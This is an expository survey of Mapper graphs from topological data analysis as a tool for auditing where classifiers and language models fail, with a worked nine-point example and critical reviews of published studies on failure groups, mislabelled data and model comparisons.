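# Mapper graphs as a global audit of model behaviour, and their sensitivity to filter and cover choices

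## What is a Mapper graph, and how can it describe a model's behaviour?

A Mapper graph summarizes a cloud of data points. Each node stands for a cluster of points that lie close together, and an edge joins two nodes when their clusters share at least one point. The Mapper algorithm, which draws these graphs, comes from topological data analysis, a branch of applied mathematics that studies the shape of data, including how many separate pieces a data set has, where it branches and whether it forms loops. Singh, Mémoli and Carlsson (2007), in *Topological Methods for the Analysis of High Dimensional Data Sets*, presented it at a computer graphics symposium as a way to extract simple descriptions from data with many dimensions. Madukpe, Ugoala and Zulkepli (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of the Mapper Algorithm, a Topological Data Analysis Technique*, reviewed 89 papers on Mapper and its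 variants and found little activity before 2015 and fast growth after 2017, much of it in biology and medicine.

The points in those studies were mostly patients, genes or brain scans. Points can also be inputs to a machine-learning model, and if the analyst knows which inputs the model got wrong, the graph shows where the model succeeds and fails.

### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model gets right, so very different patterns of error can produce the same accuracy. In *Fibres of Failure*, Carlsson, Carlsson and Vejdemo-Johansson (2018) trained a small neural network to read handwritten digits. It read 99.05% of 10,000 clean test images correctly, but only 40.45% of 10,000 copies with randomly flipped pixels. Its accuracy on the two sets combined is just under 70%, which is far from its accuracy on either set.

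In that example, the experimenters had made the split themselves and knew where to look. Sometimes disagreement among the people who labelled the data suggests where to look. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2025) uses tweets that five people each marked as offensive or not. In earlier work on the same tweets, classifiers reached an F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of about 0.91 where all five annotators agreed, but only 0.62 where they split three to two.

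*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures for judging whether a group of inputs deserves a warning. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall in the group. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones, so a ratio of 0.5 means one wrong answer in three. The paper applies both to MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted under 49 curriculum standards. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, one standard reached a ratio of 0.5, and it held 11.2% of the model's errors. For the older GPT-3.5-turbo, five standards reached that ratio and together held 37.6% of the errors, after one standard with 0% accuracy was excluded as an outlier. GPT-3.5-turbo did so badly on the mathematics questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language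 models, that every subject reached the ratio.

So errors do cluster, though most of GPT-4o's errors fell outside the one standard that qualified. Those errors may have been scattered, or they may have clustered in ways that don't match any curriculum standard, and we can't tell which from the labels. The groups in a Mapper graph are formed from the data, so nobody has to name them beforehand. The graph also shows which groups are adjacent, so an analyst can see whether two failing groups belong to one region or lie far apart with successes in between. Explanations of single predictions, such as those from LIME and SHAP, do not give this overview.

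### How Mapper builds the graph

Mapper starts from a finite set of points and a rule for measuring the distance between any two of them. The points may have three coordinates or nine thousand.

The analyst then picks a filter, also called a lens, which is a function that assigns each point one or a few numbers. For points on the surface of a statue, the filter could be height above the floor. Carlsson and colleagues say that analysts usually use one, two or three filter functions. This is largely because using more requires too much computation. In *Machine Learning Explanations*, Saul and Arendt (2018) give the example of a classifier with ten classes. Dividing the ranges of two filters into ten intervals each gives 100 boxes, while doing the same with all ten class probabilities as filters gives 10 billion.

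Next comes the cover, a set of overlapping intervals laid over the filter's range (or overlapping boxes, if there are several filters). Carlsson and colleagues give a formula. If the filter runs from a to b, divide that range into N equal parts of width Δ = (b − a)/N, then widen each part by a proportion p. Interval number s runs from

a + (s − 1 − p/2)Δ to a + (s + p/2)Δ.

Each interval has length (1 + p)Δ and overlaps the next by pΔ. N is the resolution. As a fraction of the interval's length, the overlap is p/(1 + p), so p = 1/3 gives an overlap of a quarter. Some authors report p itself as the overlap, so anyone comparing percentages across papers has to check which length they refer to.

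For each interval, Mapper collects the points whose filter values fall inside it. A point whose value falls where two intervals overlap goes into both collections. Two points with the same filter value can still be far apart, like two hilltops of equal height, so Mapper runs a clustering algorithm inside each collection, using the original distances. Singh and colleagues left the clustering method open. The simplest choice is single linkage with a fixed threshold, which links any two points at or below a certain distance and treats all points connected by a chain of links as one cluster. In the papers that Madukpe and colleagues list, the most common choices are hierarchical agglomerative clustering, which merges the nearest groups step by step, and DBSCAN, which grows clusters from dense regions and treats isolated points as noise. Noise points drop out of the graph, which is a problem for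 an audit because a model is likely to go wrong on isolated, unusual inputs.

Each cluster becomes a node, and two nodes are joined by an edge if their clusters share a point. Clusters from the same interval never share a point, because the clustering assigns each point to at most one of them. Edges therefore only join clusters from overlapping intervals, and if no intervals overlapped, the graph would have no edges.

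Mapper can add a filled triangle between three nodes whose clusters all share a point, and a solid tetrahedron between four such nodes. A point, edge, triangle, tetrahedron or higher analogue is called a simplex, and a collection of simplices that fit together along their faces is called a simplicial complex. Mapper's full output is a simplicial complex, but Sen, Singh and Tiwari (2026) point out in *A Three Axis Evaluation Framework for Mapper Algorithms* that analysts mostly draw only the nodes and edges, and that "Mapper graph" commonly refers to this reduced version.

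### A worked example with nine inputs

Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes, and nine test inputs lie along a line at positions 0 to 8. The model classifies an input correctly only when it gives the true class a probability above 0.5.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of true class | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
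| Outcome | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong |

The model gets five of nine right, an accuracy of about 56%. The filter is the probability of the true class, and three intervals cover its range: 0 to 0.4, 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.6 to 1.0. The resolution is therefore 3. Each interval is 0.4 long and shares 0.1 with the next, so the overlap is 25%. Single-linkage clustering links points at distance 1 or less.

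| Interval | Inputs inside it | Clusters | Errors in each cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | 0, 1, 7, 8 | {0,1} and {7,8} | 2 of 2, and 2 of 2 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 | {1,2,3} and {5,6,7} | 1 of 3, and 1 of 3 |
| 0.6 to 1.0 | 3, 4, 5 | {3,4,5} | 0 of 3 |

The low interval breaks into two clusters because inputs 1 and 7 are six units apart with nothing in the interval to bridge the distance. The middle interval breaks in two as well, since input 4, which would have linked 3 to 5, has too high a probability to be in it. That makes five nodes. Input 1 belongs to both {0,1} and {1,2,3}, so an edge joins those two. Inputs 3, 5 and 7 supply the other three edges in the same way, and the graph is a path:

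{0,1} – {1,2,3} – {3,4,5} – {5,6,7} – {7,8}

The error rates along the path are 2/2, 1/3, 0/3, 1/3 and 2/2, and the rate over all nine inputs is 4/9. The two end nodes are far above the overall rate and the three nodes between them are below it, so the graph has two separate failure regions, with the inputs the model handles best between them.

A histogram of the probabilities would put all four errors in one low-probability bar, since inputs 0 and 8 both have 0.10 and inputs 1 and 7 both have 0.35. The clustering separates inputs 0 and 1 from inputs 7 and 8 because it uses the positions of the inputs themselves. If these were real inputs, someone would now examine the two pairs separately, since the model might be failing for a different reason in each.

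The sizes of the five nodes add up to 13, although there are only nine inputs, because four inputs sit in two nodes each. Adding up errors node by node overcounts in the same way, so an error total for a region of this graph or a larger one has to count each input once. Node {1,2,3} has one wrong answer and two right ones, so its error ratio (wrong answers divided by right ones) is 0.5, just enough to pass the cutoff that Stringham and colleagues used. Yet its error rate is below this model's average. In larger graphs too, a fixed cutoff and a comparison with the average can give different results for the same node. For a model that does badly overall, the comparison is usually more useful because it shows where the model is worse than usual.

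All of this holds for one filter, one cover and one clustering threshold, and other settings can produce a different graph from the same nine inputs.

### The nerve and the Reeb graph

Mapper turns overlapping clusters into a graph using the nerve, a much older construction from topology. A cover of a space is a collection of sets that together contain every point in the space. The nerve of a cover is the simplicial complex with one node for each set, an edge for each pair of sets that overlap, a triangle for each three that share a point, and so on in higher dimensions. Under suitable conditions, the nerve keeps the shape of the space, up to stretching and bending. One sufficient condition is that every set, and every overlap between sets, is a single piece without holes that could be shrunk to a point. Saul and Arendt warn that there is little guarantee of this with real data.

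An upright circle shows why Mapper needs its clustering step. Suppose the filter is height, and the heights are covered by a low, a middle and a high band, each overlapping the next. The middle band contains two separate arcs of the circle, one on the left and one on the right. If both arcs are treated as one set, the nerve is a path of three nodes and loses the circle's hole. Splitting them into two sets preserves the hole, because the nerve is then a ring of four nodes. Carrière and Oudot (2015), in *Structure and Stability of the 1-Dimensional Mapper*, define Mapper for continuous spaces this way. They pull the intervals back to the space, split each resulting set into its connected pieces, and take the nerve. A finite set of points has no connected pieces in the strict sense, so Mapper uses clusters instead.

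As the bands get thinner, each one approaches a level set, which is the set of all points with one particular filter value. The Reeb graph of the filter is formed by shrinking each connected piece of every level set to a single point and tracking how these points join up as the value changes. For the circle, the Reeb graph is a loop, because there are two points at every height between the bottom and the top, and they merge at both ends. For the nine inputs, suppose the probability varies smoothly along the line, rising from 0.10 to 0.90 and then falling again. Every value below 0.90 then occurs at two separate places, so the Reeb graph has two branches that meet at 0.90. The path of five nodes is a coarse version of this graph.

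Carrière and Oudot call Mapper a "pixelized version" of the Reeb graph, with the cover setting the size of the pixels. A branch or hole in the Reeb graph may be missing from the Mapper graph, depending on where the cover's intervals end. Once the filter is fixed, the Reeb graph is the standard for judging whether a Mapper graph is correct, but it doesn't help the analyst decide whether the filter was a sensible choice.

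### Counting pieces and loops

Two counts give a rough description of a graph's shape. The component count, β0, is the number of separate pieces. The cycle rank, β1, is the number of independent loops, and one gets it by taking the number of edges, subtracting the number of nodes and adding the number of pieces. It is also the largest number of edges that one could delete without breaking any piece apart. The nine-point graph has four edges, five nodes and one piece, so its cycle rank is 4 − 5 + 1 = 0. The ring from the circle has 4 − 4 + 1 = 1. (Persistence diagrams go further and record the filter values at which each branch or loop begins and ends.)

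Either count is easy to overinterpret. The nine-point graph is a single piece but has two failure regions. The number of failure regions is the number of pieces left after deleting the nodes that are not failing.

A Mapper graph can contain loops where the data have no hole. When three clusters share a point, the full complex contains a filled triangle, which has no hole, but the graph keeps only the triangle's three sides and so has a cycle rank of 1. With two filters, four boxes overlap around each crossing of the grid, and a point there can belong to four clusters at once. The four nodes are then all joined to one another by six edges, which contribute 6 − 4 + 1 = 3 loops. A single filter with an overlap below one half avoids the problem, because only neighbouring intervals meet and no point can be in three of them. Sen and colleagues say that the cycle rank of a Mapper graph need not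 match the number of holes in the underlying data, and they treat it as a measure of how complicated the graph is, which seems right.

### What the points can be

To build a Mapper graph of a model's behaviour, the analyst must choose a list of numbers to represent each input. The most direct choice is the input itself. For example, Saul and Arendt built a graph for a leaf classifier using the 14 measured features that describe each leaf, such as elongation and smoothness.

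Most Mapper work on neural networks describes each input by numbers from inside the model. These are usually activations, the outputs of the network's individual units, or an embedding, the list of numbers by which the model represents an input, which is often just the activations of one layer. Rair and colleagues take 1,024 numbers per tweet from the last layer of RoBERTa-Large, a language model they had trained further to detect offensive language. Carlsson and colleagues describe each digit image by 9,472 activations from three layers. In *Mapper Interactive* (2020), Zhou and colleagues present a software toolbox for Mapper and use the 512 activations at the last layer of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. Another option is to describe each input by its feature attributions, the scores a local explanation gives to its features. Two inputs are then close if the model appears to have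 used the same features for both.

Choosing between raw inputs and activations determines what "close" means. A cluster of raw inputs holds things that resemble each other on the measured features, while a cluster of activations holds things that the network processes alike. People who look for failure patterns usually hope that the two groupings match. *Efficient Failure Pattern Identification of Predictive Algorithms* (2023) assumes that a classifier's activations carry the semantic features it uses, so nearness among them "could indicate" similar meaning. The hedge is appropriate. A network may confuse two kinds of picture precisely because it represents them alike, and the failing cluster will then look like a jumble to a human. Such a cluster still reflects a fact about the network, but one that is harder to describe or act on.

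### What the filter can be

Some filters measure how well the model did. One is the error, and a finer one is the probability the model gave to the true class, which the nine-point example used. Both need correct labels for every input.

Others use the model's output and no labels. Saul and Arendt use all the predicted class probabilities and avoid the 10 billion boxes by making the cover from one set for each class and rank. For example, an input belongs to the set "spindle, second place" if spindle is its second most probable class and has a probability above 1/m, where m is the number of classes.

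Many filters use only the geometry of the points. The first principal component is a point's position along the direction in which the data vary most, and principal components are the most frequent filter in the papers that Madukpe and colleagues list. The L2 norm is the length of the vector. Stringham and colleagues interpret it as the strength of the model's response to an input, and Purvine and colleagues use it for ResNet-18 activations in *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations* (2022). Eccentricity measures how far a point lies from the others, so it can be used to find outliers. Rair and colleagues try these three filters and a projection that follows the boundary between the two classes, with two random projections as a baseline. Few studies include a random baseline, although it is an easy way to check whether a pattern depends on the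 chosen filter. If the pattern is just as clear under a random filter, it depends little on what the chosen filter measures.

### Colouring by error and filtering by error

An analyst can colour the graph's nodes by anything known about the points in them, and for an audit the obvious choice is the error rate. In Rathore and colleagues' interactive tool, *TopoAct* (2019), hovering over a node shows the number of activation vectors in it and their average filter value. Purvine and colleagues draw each node as a pie chart of its class labels.

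Error can thus enter a Mapper graph either while it is being built or when it is annotated afterwards, and the resulting graphs look alike but mean different things. Stringham and colleagues build the graph from embeddings, with vector length as the filter, and only then mark the nodes that contain wrong answers. Rair and colleagues likewise examine labels and predictions after building the graph. Because the errors play no part in the construction, finding them concentrated in a few neighbouring nodes is a discovery about the model. But they may not be concentrated, and a small group of failures can sit inside a large node of successes and barely change its colour.

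Carlsson and colleagues include the model's error in the filter. Their four filters are the first principal component, the probability of the predicted digit, the probability of the true digit, and the true digit itself. Mapper only clusters points with similar filter values, so this separates inputs that the model handles well from those it handles badly. They say this guarantees that every group is homogeneous in its errors, but that holds only to the extent that the intervals are narrow. In the nine-point example, the middle interval straddles 0.5, and two of the five nodes mix right and wrong answers. Carlsson and colleagues also left the network's ten output probabilities out of the activations used to compute distance, because those probabilities relate directly to the quantities in the filter.

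When error is in the filter, Mapper will produce high-error nodes for any model that makes mistakes, so their presence is not a discovery. Carlsson and colleagues colour their graph by the probability of the true digit, which is one of its filters, so the colours were bound to separate cleanly. The informative features are those the filter does not fix, namely how many separate clusters the failures form, how large they are, and which inputs they contain. The nine-point graph was certain to have low-probability nodes, given errors at 0.10 and 0.35, but it has two of them, at opposite ends, because of where the inputs lie.

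## What has Mapper shown about where classifiers fail?

Carlsson and colleagues wanted to sort a network's mistakes into kinds and correct each kind separately. Their work on handwritten digits is from 2018, and the two other methods in this section are from 2022 and 2023. The networks are small or old by present standards, so the results matter mainly as evidence about Mapper.

### From errors to failure groups

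The digit classifier was trained only on clean images. To produce mistakes, the researchers flipped a quarter of the pixels in a copy of each test image. They shuffled the 10,000 clean and 10,000 noisy images together, split them into five equal parts, and built five graphs, each from 16,000 images with the other 4,000 held back. They measured how far apart two images were by the straight-line distance between their 9,472 activations, after rescaling each activation by its variance so that a few highly variable units could not dominate.

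With the two probabilities, the true digit and the first principal component as filters, images share a node only if they show the same digit, the network was about equally sure of them, and their activations are close. Such a graph has too many nodes to read one by one, so Carlsson and colleagues grouped them by community detection, which looks for parts of a graph with many connections inside and few to the outside. They first weighted the edges, making an edge stronger the more similar its two nodes were in average error. Hierarchical clustering on the weighted graph then gave a tree of possible groupings, and they used a standard score called modularity to choose where to cut it.

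A group counted as a "failure mode" if it held at least 15 images and the network's accuracy on them was below 99.05%, its accuracy on clean images. This cutoff is lenient. The network's accuracy on the mixed images was only about 70%, so a group with 95% accuracy would count as a failure mode even though the network did far better on it than on average.

Four of the five graphs yielded 41 failure groups, and the fifth yielded 37. These similar counts are weaker evidence of stability than they seem, because any two of the graphs share three quarters of their images, and two graphs can have the same number of groups but different groups.

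On average, the failure groups of one graph held 4,937 images, all but about ten of them noisy. That was easy to achieve, because 5,955 of the network's 6,050 errors (98.4%) were on noisy images. A plain list of errors would have pointed to the noise just as well.

The method did badly on the harder test of finding errors on clean images. The network misclassified 95 clean images, about 76 of which went into each graph. Even if every clean image in the failure groups was a mistake, more than 60 mistakes were outside those groups. They must have been in groups of fewer than 15 images, or in groups where the network was right at least 99.05% of the time. An auditor of a model that is usually right will mostly be looking for mistakes like these, which are few and scattered among correct classifications.

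### The correction layer

For each failure group, Carlsson and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the group's images from all others. When one of these classifiers assigns a new image to its group, the group's true digit replaces the network's prediction. For example, if a group consists of 5s that the network misclassifies as 8s, a new image assigned to that group is labelled 5.

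The experiments used three kinds of classifier: logistic regression, a linear support vector machine (which separates two classes with a flat boundary) and naive Bayes (which treats each input variable as independent). The table gives the percentage of digits classified correctly.

| | Held-back images, about half of them noisy | 10,000 images with new noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 69.40 | 41.14 |
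| With logistic regression | 75.45 | 59.57 |
| With support vector machine | 75.83 | 60.47 |
| With naive Bayes | 73.33 | 48.34 |

The best correction layer added more than 19 percentage points on the images with new noise. Only 0.32% of the images it picked out for correction were clean, compared with 6.85% of those picked out by naive Bayes.

For the last column, the researchers added new noise to the same 10,000 handwritten digits they had used to build the graphs, so the classifiers had already processed most of these digits in another noisy copy. The held-back images allow a rough check. The layer hardly affected the clean half of that set, so nearly all of the 6.43-point gain must have come from the noisy half, which works out to about 13 points on the noisy images. That is well below 19, and the reuse of digits may account for part of the gap.

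A larger problem is that the experiment lacks two comparisons. The correction layer needs thousands of noisy images with correct labels, and anyone who has those could retrain the network on them instead. Carlsson and colleagues did not try this, nor did they train a support vector machine to classify the noisy digits directly, without a graph. The second comparison would be more informative, because the correction layer is itself a digit classifier. Every failure group has a true digit, so assigning an image to a group means classifying its digit a second time, and the 40 or so group classifiers have together learned to do this from noisy images. They would be expected to outperform a network trained without noise. The experiment shows that the failure groups can be recognized in new images, but it doesn't show that the Mapper graph was needed for the improvement.

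### Error as a filter

Carlsson and colleagues used error three times before they looked at any result. The filter uses the probability of the true digit, which is their measure of error. The edge weights favour groups with a constant level of error, and the rule for which groups to keep also depends on error. We should therefore expect the groups to have high and fairly uniform error.

Shuffling the nine inputs from the worked example shows how much such a filter settles in advance. Move the nine probabilities around among the nine positions in any way at all. The lowest interval will still contain exactly the four wrong inputs, and every node from that interval will still have an error rate of 100%. If the wrong inputs land at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, they form one node. If they land at 0, 3, 5 and 8, they form four nodes with one input each. Only the number and make-up of the nodes change.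 (How to tell a real pattern in them from chance is a separate problem.)

Using the true digit as a filter has a similar effect. It keeps misread 3s apart from misread 7s, so if the network misread enough of every digit, this filter alone guaranteed at least ten failure groups. The other thirty or so come from some mixture of real differences in the activations and further cuts along the remaining filters, but we can't tell from the counts alone how much each contributed.

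The filter is a sensible choice for Carlsson and colleagues' purpose. They wanted groups that a single correction would fit, so they needed every group to have one true digit and one level of error, and the filter forces this.

The filters forced some, but not all, of the results in their closer look at the digit 5. They compared three failure groups (30, 40 and 47) with group 50, whose 5s the network classifies correctly. In all three failure groups, the network favoured 8, with an average probability between 0.5 and 0.9. For each failure group, they picked the five units of a late layer whose activations differed most from those in group 50, as measured by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They then drew saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a unit.

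Two units, 24 and 81, seemed to detect 5s. Their saliency maps were blank, meaning the unit did not respond, for 82% and 92% of the images in group 40 and for 71% and 84% of those in group 47. In group 30, where the network still gave 5 a noticeable probability, the figures were 36% and 61%. Much of this follows from the sorting, because units that detect 5s are unlikely to respond to images that the network gives almost no chance of being a 5. The maps for units that seemed to detect 8s are more informative. They often highlighted noise that closed the open loops of a written 5, making it look like an 8. No filter referred to loops, so this is a finding about the network, although it rests on people's reading of the maps.

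### A second test, in a steelworks

The journal version, *Fibers of Failure* (Carlsson, Vejdemo-Johansson and colleagues, 2020), repeats the digit experiment and adds a case with real errors. It reports only logistic regression for the digits, so its headline gain is 18.43 points, and it again compares the correction layer only with the uncorrected network.

The new case is a small neural network that predicts how much electrical energy an electric arc furnace will use to melt one batch of steel. The researchers built a Mapper graph from 9,533 batches, each described by 48 variables such as the weight of the raw materials and the length of delays. The filters were the first principal component, the model's error and the true energy use. They tested the correction on 2,384 later batches, to match how such a model would be used in practice. For a numerical prediction, the correction subtracts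 the average error of the group. They applied it only where the batches that a classifier picked out for a group had errors of the same sign as the group's, since shifting a mixed group would make some of its predictions worse.

The graph contained a group of 213 batches for which the model predicted 2,350 kilowatt-hours too much on average, and another of 355 for which it predicted 2,970 too little. The correction reduced the standard deviation of the error only from 1,988 to 1,867 kilowatt-hours and raised the share of variance explained only from 0.50 to 0.56. The worst overestimate grew from 6,520 to 7,123 kilowatt-hours. Carlsson and colleagues say the gain of 121 kilowatt-hours is hard to justify in practice, because it is about what 300 kilograms less scrap would save, and the plant's weighing could be off by that much. They also picked the best of seven versions of the correction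 by its performance on the test batches, so even this small gain is somewhat overstated.

Their 2018 preprint mentioned a different furnace model, for temperature, and reported a "significant improvement" from the same kind of correction but gave no figures. The energy model is better documented, and the effect of its correction nearly vanished with natural errors and later data.

Inspecting the groups was more useful because it found something an engineer could act on. For each of four large groups, the researchers looked for the variables that differed most from the rest of the data. Two of the seven raw material types, C and D, stood out in all four groups. The model already had both as inputs, so it was evidently misjudging their effect on energy use. The natural test would be whether a model with better information about these two materials makes fewer errors, but nobody has reported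 doing this.

### Splitting by one class at a time

Using error as the filter requires a correct label for every input. Liu, Dey and Gleich (2022), in *Topological structure of complex predictions*, instead use the model's predicted probabilities for all classes at once. Ordinary Mapper handles this badly because most of its boxes end up nearly empty. When they ran it on a ten-class image set, dividing each of the ten filters into ten intervals, they got one large piece for each class and little else. About 28% of the images were in tiny fragments or dropped out as noise. Other settings might have done better, but they describe the same trouble in extensive trials.

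Liu and colleagues' own method starts from a graph of the inputs, in which an edge means that two inputs are related. An edge between two products in a shop can mean that customers buy them together. For images, they connect each one to its five nearest neighbours in the model's embedding. The method then follows these steps.

1. Smooth the probabilities, so that neighbouring inputs don't differ too sharply. If P holds the original probabilities, with one row for each input and one column for each class, each round computes a new version as half of P plus half of the average over each input's neighbours in the previous version. Five or ten rounds are enough. Then rescale each class to run from 0 to 1.
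2. Take a connected piece of the graph and find the class whose probability varies most within it. Cut that range in the middle and extend the lower half slightly, so that the two halves overlap. If the probability of "gas pump" runs from 0.1 to 0.9, an extension of 10% gives the intervals 0.1 to 0.54 and 0.5 to 0.9.
3. Split the inputs in each half into the pieces that the graph still connects. Go back to step 2 with any piece that is still too large. The suggested limit is 5% of the size of the smallest class.
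4. Merge any piece of five or fewer inputs with the neighbouring piece whose probabilities are closest to its own.
5. Make each remaining piece a node, and join two nodes if they share an input.
6. Look for fragments of the result with five or fewer nodes, and connect each to the rest with an extra edge at the point where the probabilities match best.

The method's advantage comes from steps 2 and 3, which cut along a class only where that class varies. It therefore never has to lay out billions of boxes and can handle a thousand classes. Liu and colleagues call the result a Reeb network. It is close to a Mapper graph, but an edge from step 6 joins two nodes that have no inputs in common. Step 6 also guarantees that few small pieces survive, so the component count depends partly on the size limit the analyst chose.

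None of the six steps uses true labels, so a concentration of errors in one part of a Reeb network is a finding, unlike a concentration in the digit graph. The separation between predicted classes, however, comes directly from the filters.

### Estimating errors without test labels

Liu and colleagues also use the Reeb network to estimate which predictions are wrong. They expand each node back into its inputs and spread the known labels of the training inputs along the edges for 10 or 20 rounds. Every other input then receives a mixture of labels from the training inputs around it. The estimated error is one minus the share of the mixture that matches the model's prediction. For example, if a product's mixture is 80% "router" and 20% "networking product", and the model predicted "networking product", the estimated error is 0.8.

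They score these estimates by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen right one. A useless estimate scores 0.5 and a perfect one 1. On 1,000 artificial points in a three-class spiral, the estimate reached 0.95, while the model's own uncertainty (one minus its top probability) reached 0.87.

The gap was much wider on a real problem. The BRCA1 gene is one in which harmful mutations raise the risk of breast cancer, and ClinVar, a public database, records which known variants doctors and laboratories consider harmful. Liu and colleagues took 23,376 of these records, described each by how it changes the output of a network that predicts gene activity from DNA, and trained a simple classifier on half of them. The error estimate had an AUC of 0.90, against 0.66 for the model's uncertainty. When they reversed every prediction whose estimated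 error was higher than the model's probability for it, accuracy on the test half rose from 0.78 to 0.86. (Accuracy on the training half rose from 0.87 to 0.98, but those variants' own labels feed into the estimate.)

These are good results for label spreading, but it is less clear how much the Reeb network contributes to them. The model's uncertainty is a weak baseline because it uses none of the training labels around an input, while the error estimate uses all of them. Spreading the same labels over the original nearest-neighbour graph would be a fairer comparison. Liu and colleagues grant that other methods can produce similar estimates, but they argue that theirs lets a person see on the map why a prediction is suspect.

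### Wrong labels

Several of the regions that looked like model failures were faults in the data. In a set of 39,747 computer products from Amazon, the model had trouble separating "routers" from "networking products" and "data storage" from "computer components". The products in the mixed regions were mostly modems and wireless access points in the first case and internal drives in the second. A router is a networking product, and an internal drive is a component, so no model could get these right consistently. A second, newer network had the same difficulty, both on these products and on an older version of the data set. Someone who saw only the error rate for routers might have tried to improve the model instead of fixing the categories.

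The clearest example comes from Imagenette, a set of about 13,400 images from ten easily distinguished classes. In the region of "gas pump" predictions, Liu and colleagues noticed seven images labelled "cassette player" that show cars. They suspect the pictures came from sale listings that mentioned a cassette player.

Liu and colleagues checked the finding by retraining the model 100 times. On average, the model's prediction differed from the false label for only 1.3 of the seven images, because it had usually learned to repeat that label. A list of errors would therefore have omitted most of them. On the map, all seven lay close together and next to another class in 74 of the 100 runs, and at least four did in every run. Seven images drawn at random never met the same criteria in 10,000 tries. This is better support than most Mapper findings have, but they retrained only the last layer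 and built the neighbour graph from the layer before it. The 100 maps thus rest on the same neighbours and differ only in the predicted probabilities, and a network trained from scratch might have placed the cars elsewhere.

Liu and colleagues used chest X-rays to test their method against independent judgement. The public collection they used has 112,120 images. A program extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports, so many are wrong. Experienced radiologists had relabelled 810 of the test images, and they judged that 222 of the original labels were wrong about whether the image was normal. Liu and colleagues flagged a label when it clashed with the error estimate, for example when the model classified an image as abnormal and the images around it were labelled abnormal, but the image was itself labelled normal.

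The Mapper-based method flagged 265 labels, of which 138 (52%) were wrong according to the radiologists' labels. These made up 62% of all the wrong labels. A random choice of 265 images would have caught about 73 wrong labels. The method's AUC was 0.75, against 0.60 for a method based on the model's confidence. Its performance varied considerably across the map. In the component with the most wrong labels, 14 of 17 flags were correct. Another 208 images lay in components with no wrong labels, so all 33 flags there were false. A hospital could use the flags to decide which images to recheck first, but not to correct labels automatically.

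Liu and colleagues make a weaker argument of the same kind from the gene data. They looked at 2,031 variants for which their error estimate was badly off, spread over 771 nodes, and found that 662 of those nodes contained at least one record with an insignificant or conflicting result. They conclude that doubtful labels explain many of the bad estimates. That may be right, but a node can hold dozens of variants, so it could easily include a doubtful record by chance. The result would be more informative if compared with the proportion of other nodes that contain such a record.

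### Comparing two models on one map

When two models' probabilities are used together as filters, Mapper separates the inputs on which the models disagree. Liu and colleagues compared AlexNet with ResNet-50, then ResNet-50 with VOLO, on 1.3 million ImageNet images in a thousand classes. AlexNet, the oldest, classifies about 60% of test images correctly, ResNet-50 about 75% and VOLO about 87%. The first comparison used 2,000 filters, took a little over seven hours and produced 63,239 nodes in 3,395 separate pieces.

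Mapper graphs help show which images a more accurate model classifies better, which overall accuracy does not reveal. For the class "screwdriver", AlexNet and ResNet-50 both did well when the handle and the tip were clearly visible. When only one of them showed, or when a person was using the tool, AlexNet tended to fail and ResNet-50 did not. For "hook", ResNet-50 often predicted "chain" if the image contained both, and it did poorly on hooks of unusual shape, while VOLO did better. For "desktop computer", ResNet-50 and VOLO had nearly the same accuracy but misclassified different images.

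People came up with all of these descriptions by looking at the images in a region and naming what they have in common. The descriptions are plausible and easy to test, for instance by covering the handle in pictures that AlexNet gets right. Without such a test, we can't rule out that the handle just tends to appear with something else that affects the network's output, such as a plain background.

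### Maps of where a classifier succeeds

The same construction can also describe where a classifier succeeds. In *Topological Interpretability for Deep-Learning*, Spannaus, Hanson and colleagues (2023) studied a network trained on 236,519 cancer pathology reports to predict, among other things, where in the body the tumour began. Like Carlsson and colleagues, they included the true label and its predicted probability among the filters, which guaranteed that regions of high and low accuracy would appear and that each region would have a single label.

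Spannaus and colleagues then took the nodes in which the network was right more than 97% of the time and looked for the words most typical of them, hoping to learn what the network relies on. They published a list of 25 words for each of breast and prostate cancer. Eleven words are on both lists, including "absent", "obvious" and "firm", and neither list contains "breast" or "prostate". They point out that one shared word, "htn", stands for hypertension, a known risk factor for both cancers, and acknowledge that other shared words are just part of how such reports are written. Report-writing conventions seem to explain most of the words on the lists. Words that are common in correctly classified reports may not be words the network uses, and removing them from the reports to see whether the predictions change would test this directly.

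Spannaus and colleagues also applied the method to messages from four online discussion groups. Most of each group formed one large connected region, but some messages about atheism and religion formed small separate pieces. They think these messages are likely to be misclassified because the two groups share much of their vocabulary. They give no error rates for the pieces, so this remains a guess about where the classifier fails. They suggest that the words typical of low-accuracy regions could expose wrong labels or systematic mistakes, but they analysed only the accurate regions in detail.

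## What has Mapper shown about language models?

A language model that writes text is harder to audit than a digit classifier. Each digit image has one correct answer and the classifier gives the same output every time, so its errors are easy to identify. A summary or a piece of advice has no single correct version, so it needs a judge, which is usually another language model when there are thousands of answers. The colours on the map then reflect the judge's errors as well as the audited model's. If the judge misreads a certain type of answer, the map will show a failure region caused by the judge.

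Answers also vary from run to run, because these models normally choose each word partly at random. Suppose a node holds four questions and the model has a 70% chance of answering each one correctly. In a single run it gets all four right about 24% of the time, and at least two wrong about 35% of the time. The node can therefore switch from clean to failing even though neither the model nor the graph has changed. Asking every question several times and averaging the results helps, but it takes several times as much compute.

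Many companies don't release the activations of their language models, so the analyst has to take the embedding from another model. The clusters and edges then depend on that second model, and only the colours come from the audited one. The second model's embedding may place two sums close together when they differ only in the length of their numbers. If the audited model fails on long numbers, its failures will then be scattered across nodes that contain mostly successes.

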